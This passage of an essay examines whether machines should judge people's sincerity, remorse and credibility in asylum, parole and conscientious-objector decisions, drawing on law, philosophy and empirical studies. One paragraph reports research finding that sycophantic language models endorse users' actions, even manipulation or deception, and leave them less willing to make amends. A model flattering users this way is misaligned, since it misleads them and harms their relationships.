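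The applicant is the person most likely to spot such an omission, but she doesn't see the summary. A minister confirmed in August 2026 that the Home Office doesn't specifically tell applicants that it used AI on their claim. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) says that the official inspector of borders has asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing what to inspect next year. The Home Office replied that trained staff make the decisions and that it regularly monitors the tools.

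### Predictions and scores in courts and hiring

Courts and parole boards in the United States have used software to predict behaviour for years. COMPAS, one of the best-known programs, uses a person's record and answers to a questionnaire to estimate the risk that he will offend again. A Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after seeing his COMPAS score, and Loomis appealed, complaining that the company behind the program kept its method secret. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in 2016, but ruled that a score can't determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long.

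A risk score doesn't measure remorse. Because it depends on things like age and past convictions, a 60-year-old prisoner who feels no remorse may score better than a deeply sorry young one with many convictions. A parole board that cares about remorse only as a sign of future conduct could use a better predictor instead, but no prediction can replace remorse for a board that thinks a sorry prisoner deserves mercy.

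Employers have bought tools that come closer to judging sincerity. MIT Technology Review reported in 2020 that police departments in Salt Lake City and in Columbus, Georgia, had screened applicants with EyeDetect, which measures pupils for signs of mental effort. Its maker cited studies that found it about 85% accurate, but a psychologist on the company's own advisory board said he wouldn't yet use it outside the laboratory. The American company HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, announced in 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. It continued to assess what they said, which is more relevant to the job.

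People may trust such devices too much. In 2006, police in New Jersey accused Emmanuel Mervilus of robbery, and he offered to take a polygraph test to prove his innocence. His mother died a few days before the test, and he failed it. The examiner told the jury that the device was reliable, and Mervilus was sentenced to 11 years. An appeals court overturned the conviction in 2011, and a second jury acquitted him after 40 minutes. The participants in the experiment that PsyPost described were reluctant to believe a detector's accusations, but unlike the first jury, they hadn't heard a police officer testify that it was reliable.

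### What the law allows

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, forbids AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Elsewhere it generally allows emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. It also classes lie detectors for police and migration authorities as high-risk, where other laws permit them. Statewatch's *Annex I* lists further high-risk police uses, including systems that judge the reliability of evidence or assess personality traits. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document how the system works, test its accuracy and allow for human oversight.

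These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them.

| Use of AI | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring the emotions of workers or students | Forbidden, except for medical or safety reasons | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Recognising emotions elsewhere | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
| Lie detectors for police, border or asylum authorities | High-risk | From 2 December 2027 |
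| High-risk systems that public authorities already use by then | Have to meet the same duties | By 2 August 2030 |

Something like iBorderCtrl could therefore be legal in the EU if its makers met these duties and a law authorised its use. The Commission gives examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*. A system that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an interview and indicates his credibility to the guard is high-risk, but one that only transcribes the interview or summarises it neutrally is not. A program that highlights differences in wording between two statements also avoids the stricter rules, unless it labels a difference as a credibility concern.

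The distinction is sensible, but it depends on a system's purpose, and a summary meant to be neutral can still leave out the fact that makes a story believable. The Act does not cover the British tools because Britain has left the EU. Britain has its own guidance for government, the AI Playbook, but Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles for these tools.

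The Act also defines emotion recognition systems as those that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A language model that judged the objector's sincerity from a written statement would not count, even though content is a better guide to lies than faces are. The rules on lie detectors name police and migration authorities, not objector tribunals, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes. His tribunal might still come under the rules for courts, depending on its legal status.

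The United States has had a narrower rule since 1988. Federal law bars most private employers from giving workers polygraph tests, with exceptions for some sensitive jobs and for suspected theft. Most American courts also refuse polygraph evidence unless both sides agree to it.

### Taking one's conscience to a chatbot

Many people also discuss matters of conscience with machines when no institution has asked them to. OpenAI and outside economists analysed a large sample of conversations for *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) and classed 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection. With about 2.5 billion messages sent a day, that came to nearly 50 million a day, though most were presumably not confessions.

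A church in Lucerne put an AI Jesus in its confessional for two months in 2024. Visitors spoke to a face on a screen, which answered in many languages. The church told them not to share personal information and said the installation was not a replacement for confession. About two thirds of those who filled in a questionnaire called the conversation a spiritual experience. These respondents had chosen to take part, so their answers are weak evidence of what other churchgoers would think.

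People also rate machines' moral advice highly. In *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025), Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers to moral dilemmas with those of the philosopher who writes the New York Times' ethics column. Participants found the model's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful. They were judging how the advice read, so the study doesn't show whether it helped anyone act better.

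Someone who confesses to a chatbot has little reason to lie to it, but he may well deceive himself, and the chatbot gets only his side. Myra Cheng and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) that the 11 models they examined approved of users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. In experiments with 1,604 people, those who discussed a conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers higher. The experiments measured what people said they would do about the conflict, so it isn't known how many would have apologised.

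## Whether an accurate machine would still be the wrong judge

Suppose researchers have tested the tribunal's program on men whose real reasons later came to light, and it correctly identified 99% of the sincere men and 99% of the liars. Many people would still not want it to decide whether the applicant goes to prison. To justify this, they need a reason that doesn't depend on the program making mistakes.

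### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist, in the 1960s. He was disturbed that users thought it was intelligent, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book about what computers should not do. In it he criticized John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence". By Weizenbaum's account, McCarthy had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing".

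McCarthy wrote a hostile review, and the two men exchanged replies that April. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) wrote that he saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. But he argued that its intelligence would always be "alien" to ours in some human affairs, because it would learn about the world through different experiences from a person's.

Berry (2024), in *Judging Computation*, quotes a stronger passage from the book, in which Weizenbaum wrote that computers can make judicial decisions, and may even get some right, but always on grounds "no human being should be willing to accept". He concluded that we should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, since we have no way of making them wise. According to Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he also distinguished deciding, a computation that people can program, from choosing,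 which takes judgment and can include emotion.

Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, turned the book into a short argument. As Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, states it:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they have to ignore the parts of experience that no language can describe.
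3. So it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

Buchanan thought the first step was hard to apply, because we sometimes want institutions to ignore most of what makes us persons. For example, an election official should count a vote without caring who cast it. Buchanan also warned that anyone who took the argument to its extreme would have to prefer the worst human decision-maker to the best program.

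The second step matters less if the program is accurate, because it can find out whether the applicant was lying without fully understanding him. The argument would then have to show that judging a man correctly without fully understanding him treats him as less than a person.

McCarthy attacked the second step in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976). People who are deaf and blind miss much ordinary experience, but he observed that they can develop views of the world surprisingly like other people's. His example has the same weakness as the studies of people born blind, because a deaf and blind person still has other experience to build on.

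In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, written to McCarthy, Benjamin Kuipers (1976), then at MIT's AI laboratory, suggested a different way to understand the objection. He wrote that an enormous cultural gulf would separate an intelligent computer from people, and that social scientists know a good deal about how much culture a judge or psychiatrist has to share with a client. A computer that shares too little is unsuitable for the job. Kuipers called this a technical judgment rather than a moral one.

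His suggestion makes the objection testable, so the objection can stop being true. A language model may know more about an Iranian convert's church than the British official who interviews him. Kuipers was asking what the job requires, so a machine that does the job accurately has as much culture as the job needs, even if it doesn't belong to that culture in Monk's sense. Kuipers's objection also applies to people, since an official who knows nothing of a convert's country is unsuitable for the same technical reason.

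Weizenbaum had another worry, which would apply even to an accurate machine. He opposed psychotherapy by computer even if it "cured" people, because he feared that patients would come to see themselves as mere objects. He compared it to lobotomy, brain surgery that had "cured" some mental disorders but done terrible harm. McCarthy replied that lobotomy doesn't cure someone if it destroys essential parts of their personality.

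They disagreed about how to count the damage. On McCarthy's view, a treatment that harms the patient's idea of himself has failed, and we can look for that harm as we look for side effects. By the same reasoning, if men judged by a machine at a tribunal came away feeling like parcels on a conveyor belt, the machine would have a fault that its accuracy figure doesn't measure. Neither man had evidence about whether they would feel that way.

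Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum* (McCarthy, 1986), McCarthy set no limit on how well a program might eventually understand people. He wrote that it might know more about us than we know about ourselves, just as we know more about bacteria, dogs and apes than they know about themselves. He added that this was only an opinion and that the problem wasn't ready for anyone to work on.

### Blame and forgiveness between persons

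A bacteriologist may know everything about her bacteria, but she doesn't resent or forgive them. The philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that such responses are central to how people treat one another. If a man steps on your hand by accident, it hurts as much as if he does it out of contempt, but you resent him only if he did it out of contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings *reactive attitudes*, because they are reactions to the good or ill will people show us.

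He contrasted them with the *objective attitude*, in which we regard someone as a thing to manage, treat or train. We take this attitude towards people who are severely deranged, and sometimes towards others when we are tired of dealing with them. Strawson thought nobody could take it towards everyone all the time and still have human relationships.

On his account, a person who asks for forgiveness admits that others could properly resent the attitude he showed, and he renounces that attitude. Forgiving him means accepting this and giving up the resentment. A program that feels nothing might establish beyond doubt that a prisoner is sorry, but it can't forgive him, because it has no resentment to give up.

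This is a good argument that a machine can't forgive, but a weaker one that it can't judge, because judges don't forgive offenders either. The victim may forgive, and we expect a judge who resents the defendant to step aside. Strawson does recognize a form of resentment on behalf of others, which he calls indignation. Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment expresses a community's indignation as well as imposing hardship. If he is right, someone has to condemn the offender. But people could do so based on facts a machine found, as they already do when a laboratory matches an offender's DNA. Strawson's argument is therefore a reason for a person to pronounce the sentence, but it doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should find out if the offender is sorry.

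The argument applies even less to the objector, because he has wronged nobody and is asking the tribunal to believe him rather than seeking forgiveness.

### A claim to be understood

In *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), Richard Moran distinguishes believing a person from concluding that what he says is true. If you see someone shivering, you can infer that he is cold without trusting him. If he tells you he is cold, he gives you his word, and he may be offended if you check a thermometer instead. The formulas that Philosophy bear used on the Miami recordings treat a speaker's words like shivering, as a symptom of what he feels. If such a system exempts an applicant, he gets what he asked for without anyone having taken his word for it.

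Tribunals mostly do the same, however. They exist because the state will not take his word, and a careful member compares what he says with his letters and job history. She may end up believing him in Moran's sense, but the law doesn't require it, and he has no grounds for appeal if she exempts him after coldly adding up the evidence. He also can't demand that she feel his dread of killing as he does. Bailey may be right that people need that sort of understanding, but strangers often can't provide it, even when they try.

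A more modest claim is that somebody should listen to him and consider what he says. There is evidence that people value this for its own sake. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley had an experimenter set students a work target. Some students could give their opinion before the decision, others only after it, and others not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but even those who spoke too late to affect the target thought it fairer than did those who had no chance to speak.

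That result also suggests that an institution could make applicants feel better treated by having a kind person listen while a machine decides, even if nothing they said could change the verdict. An applicant who found out would have good reason to feel cheated. If the claim to a hearing is worth anything, what the applicant says has to reach whoever or whatever makes the decision. A language model can process every word of it, while some tired officials miss part of what they hear.

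The claim can also mean that he should be judged by his own conduct and not as one of a type. Weizenbaum's remark about unacceptable grounds makes most sense on this reading. In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagines a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers sue one spectator with no other evidence. It is 50.1% likely that he didn't pay, and a civil claim normally needs only to be more likely true than not. Yet it seems absurd for the organisers to win, since they could win against all 1,000 spectators in the same way.

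Suppose the tribunal's program were right 99% of the time only because nearly all the sincere applicants came from pacifist families and nearly all the liars did not. It would ignore everything the applicant had done, and nothing a sincere man from a military family said could change its verdict. This is a strong objection to using such a program, and it would be just as strong against a tribunal member who judged applicants by their families. The objection is to the evidence used, so it doesn't depend on whether the judge has a mind.

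### Whether judges should be liable to judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be liable to be judged. They call this *role-reversibility*, and their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts her neighbour knows that one day she could be on trial and he could be on the jury. She judges with the thought that it might have been her, and the verdict becomes something citizens do to themselves. A machine faces no such risk, so they say the legal system won't be ready for robot judges until it has robot defendants.

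Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) mean this as a matter of duty, not results. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, they write that it would be a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines became better in every practical respect.

Taken strictly, the principle would also disqualify many human judges. The army can't call up the retired judges who rule on claims of conscientious objection, and a British official who refuses an asylum claim will never have to claim asylum from Britain. They can only imagine being in the applicant's place. The principle would allow them to judge if it required only that a judge be subject to some court on some matter, but it would then lose much of its force, because being subject to traffic law, for example, doesn't make a retired judge careful when he judges another person's conscience.

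Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes a more general reply in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that role-reversibility serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve in another way, so human judges could need it even if machines don't. One purpose of making judges vulnerable might be to stop them from being harsh when harshness has no consequences for them. A machine that gained nothing from harshness might not need the restraint. If the purpose is self-government, citizens could vote to choose the machine and its standards, knowing that they or their sons might come before it.

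Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that voting for a system is different from facing the man it condemns. They would be right, and the difference seems important for a jury. For the objector, its importance depends on who votes, because voters past the age of military service could approve a harsh machine at no risk to themselves, as they can now approve a harsh tribunal.

Keeping human judges could also mean that more sincere applicants are rejected. Suppose 1,000 sincere men apply, and a human tribunal would wrongly reject 150 of them while the machine would reject 10. Using the tribunal would then send 140 more men to prison, or to war against their consciences, so that a fellow citizen could judge them. Human tribunals may do even worse, given how widely approval rates have differed between judges in the same asylum court. A duty can sometimes justify additional mistakes, and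 one more in 1,000 is easy to accept for the sake of self-government. But with 140 more, the men wrongly rejected could reasonably ask why the principle is worth more than their freedom, especially since it is supposed to protect people in their position.

### Mercy and the hope that people can change

In paragraph 102 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV warns against fully delegating decisions about jobs, credit, public services or a person's reputation to automated systems. Quoting Pope Francis, he says that these systems do not know compassion, mercy or forgiveness, or "the hope that people are able to change". In paragraph 103 he adds that a machine's apparent neutrality makes it hard to object when it excludes people, so nobody notices the injustice.

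He grants in the same paragraph that a machine can simulate empathy. He fears losing mercy as a "real political action". That position is easier to defend than a demand for warm feelings, but it also suggests a reply, because governments can put mercy into rules. On his first full day as president in January 1977, Jimmy Carter pardoned most of the men who had evaded the draft during the Vietnam War. The pardon covered them as a class, whether they had refused out of principle or fear. Carter chose to show mercy, and a clerk or a computer could then have worked out who qualified without examining anyone's motives.

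Henderson and Brennan-Marquez hold that mercy can't be automated even in principle, drawing on a tradition that includes Aristotle and Seneca. Aristotle observed that laws are general and so go wrong in some cases their makers didn't foresee. He thought a good judge should correct the law in those cases as its maker would have done. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders used on Lesbos, which bent to fit the stone. A written rule such as Carter's can't adapt to an unforeseen case. A system that learns from examples might, though whether it adapts correctly would need testing.

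For Seneca, mercy was the restraint of a ruler who could punish and chooses to punish less. Jeffrie Murphy, writing with Jean Hampton in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (1988), saw a difficulty with asking judges for this. If a judge is lenient because the offender was young or desperate, she is weighing facts that justice already required her to consider. If she is lenient for no such reason, she is unfair to the next offender, who gets the full sentence for the same crime. A machine could learn to weigh facts like youth and desperation, and it is not obvious that we should want any judge, human or machine, to be lenient without such a reason.

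Some leniency still seems to escape this dilemma. A creditor who forgives a poor man's debt gives up something he was entitled to, and he owes his other debtors no explanation. A machine can't show this kind of leniency because it has nothing of its own to give up. A government that values such leniency can let a minister pardon people after the machine has ruled, as heads of state do after courts have ruled. It would have to resist letting the machine advise on the pardons too.

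A separate problem is how much risk to take in the hope that someone might have changed. Suppose 100 prisoners have the same record and the same answers to every question, and a program correctly gives each a 70% chance of reoffending. Then 30 of them will not reoffend, but nothing in the data shows which. A parole board that refuses everyone above 50% will keep all 30 in prison. A board that wants to give people a chance to prove themselves could raise the limit to 75% and release all 100, including the 70 who will reoffend. The program's figures are the same in both cases. People have to choose how much risk to accept, and they can do so when they set the limit.

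The choice of limit doesn't capture everything people mean by hope. A prisoner who learns that someone believes in him may try harder, which makes the belief more likely to prove true. If this happens often, replacing the board with a program might raise the reoffending rate that the program was built to predict. The program could tell him that it believed in him, but nobody could know without trying it whether that would have the same effect. There is some reason to doubt it, because AI replies have a weaker effect on people who know they came from an AI.

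### Who answers for the verdict

In the other half of paragraph 103, Leo XIV objects to letting an algorithm select who is worthy "without anyone bearing responsibility for that judgment". Kuipers took a similar view in 1976, writing that until we know what it would mean for a computer to take responsibility, it must be clear that a human is responsible for whatever it does.

A tribunal could make a named member answer for the machine's verdicts by having her review and sign each one. If she signs everything, her responsibility looks like a formality. If she follows her own judgment, she may do great harm. Suppose she is right 60% of the time, the machine is right 99% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. She would then overrule the machine in about 402 of every 1,000 cases, and she would be wrong in about 396 of those.

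Buchanan takes from Weizenbaum's book the idea that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. He adds that a program becomes less dangerous if people can follow its reasoning and question its assumptions. This is good advice for the member. She should find out what the machine's verdict rests on and check that, rather than weigh her own hunch about the man's honesty against the verdict. If the machine rejected him because he had worked in a munitions factory, and his papers show that he refused the job, she can overrule it with confidence.

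The machine's stated reasons might not be its real ones, but the same is true of people. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges* (D'Amato, 1977) describes judges as "preeminently capable of rationalizing their results", and people in psychological experiments confidently explain choices they never made. A written judgment helps an applicant mainly because he can challenge it. If its reasons are false or don't support the verdict, he can appeal, whatever the judge was actually thinking. A tribunal can give him the same protection against a machine by refusing to act on any verdict that comes without evidence he can see and dispute.

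Someone also has to answer for the machine as a whole. The director of a hospital laboratory doesn't redo every blood test, but she is responsible for choosing the equipment, checking it against known samples and contacting patients when it goes wrong. In paragraph 105, Leo XIV asks for people who can account for decisions, justify and monitor them, and remedy any harm. A director could do most of this for a tribunal. She would find it harder to justify a particular verdict, because she would depend on the reasons the machine gave. She would also find it harder to check the machine against cases where the truth is known, because few applicants' real motives become known.

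So the need for responsibility places demanding conditions on how an institution uses a machine, but it doesn't show that the machine must not decide. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the law allows such decisions because of a contract or the person's consent, the person can still demand that a human intervene and can contest the result. This gives people someone to complain to, but it can't ensure that the human will judge better than the machine.

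### What people think of machine judges

Most of these arguments appeal to what people would find acceptable, which researchers have studied directly. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2018) report nine studies in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*. Participants disliked machines making moral decisions in law, medicine, war and driving, even when the decisions turned out well. This aversion was linked to a belief that machines can't fully think or feel. It was weaker when the machine only gave advice, but hard to remove altogether.

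The public therefore seems to share the intuition that judging takes a mind, but the intuition's popularity isn't evidence that it is correct. People also object to some decisions by machines more than to others. In *Understanding Perception of Algorithmic Decisions*, Min Kyung Lee (2018) asked people about decisions by managers and by algorithms. They thought an algorithm was as fair as a manager at tasks such as scheduling work, but less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, which they believed required human skills.

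In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia had participants read about legal proceedings under a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the proceedings under the human as fairer, a difference now known as the "human-AI fairness gap". The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and a decision they could understand. It seemed to come largely from doubts about whether the AI would be accurate and consider the case thoroughly. Lat mentions the gap in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* while describing a debate among lawyers.

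If those doubts are the main cause, people might accept a machine that had proved accurate, though Bigman and Gray's results suggest that some would not. But both teams asked people to imagine machines that few of them had encountered, and nobody's freedom was at stake. A man whom human tribunals had wrongly rejected twice might be more willing to accept the machine.

In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri collected written judgments about moral dilemmas from people and language models. They asked 230 participants how much they agreed with each judgment and whether they thought a person or a machine had written it. Participants generally agreed more with the machines' judgments, but they agreed less with a judgment when they believed a machine had written it, whether or not one had.

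Garcia and colleagues describe this as a bias against AI. But the participants were guessing the source, so some may have decided that a judgment came from a machine because they disliked it. Experiments that assign the AI label at random avoid this problem. Those on empathy found that the label alone made a reply seem less caring, and probably both the bias and the reverse inference occur.

Either way, the machine's judgments were more acceptable to people who did not recognise them as a machine's. A tribunal could therefore make its verdicts more popular by having a machine write them and a member read them out as her own, but it would then be deceiving everyone who came before it to prove their honesty.
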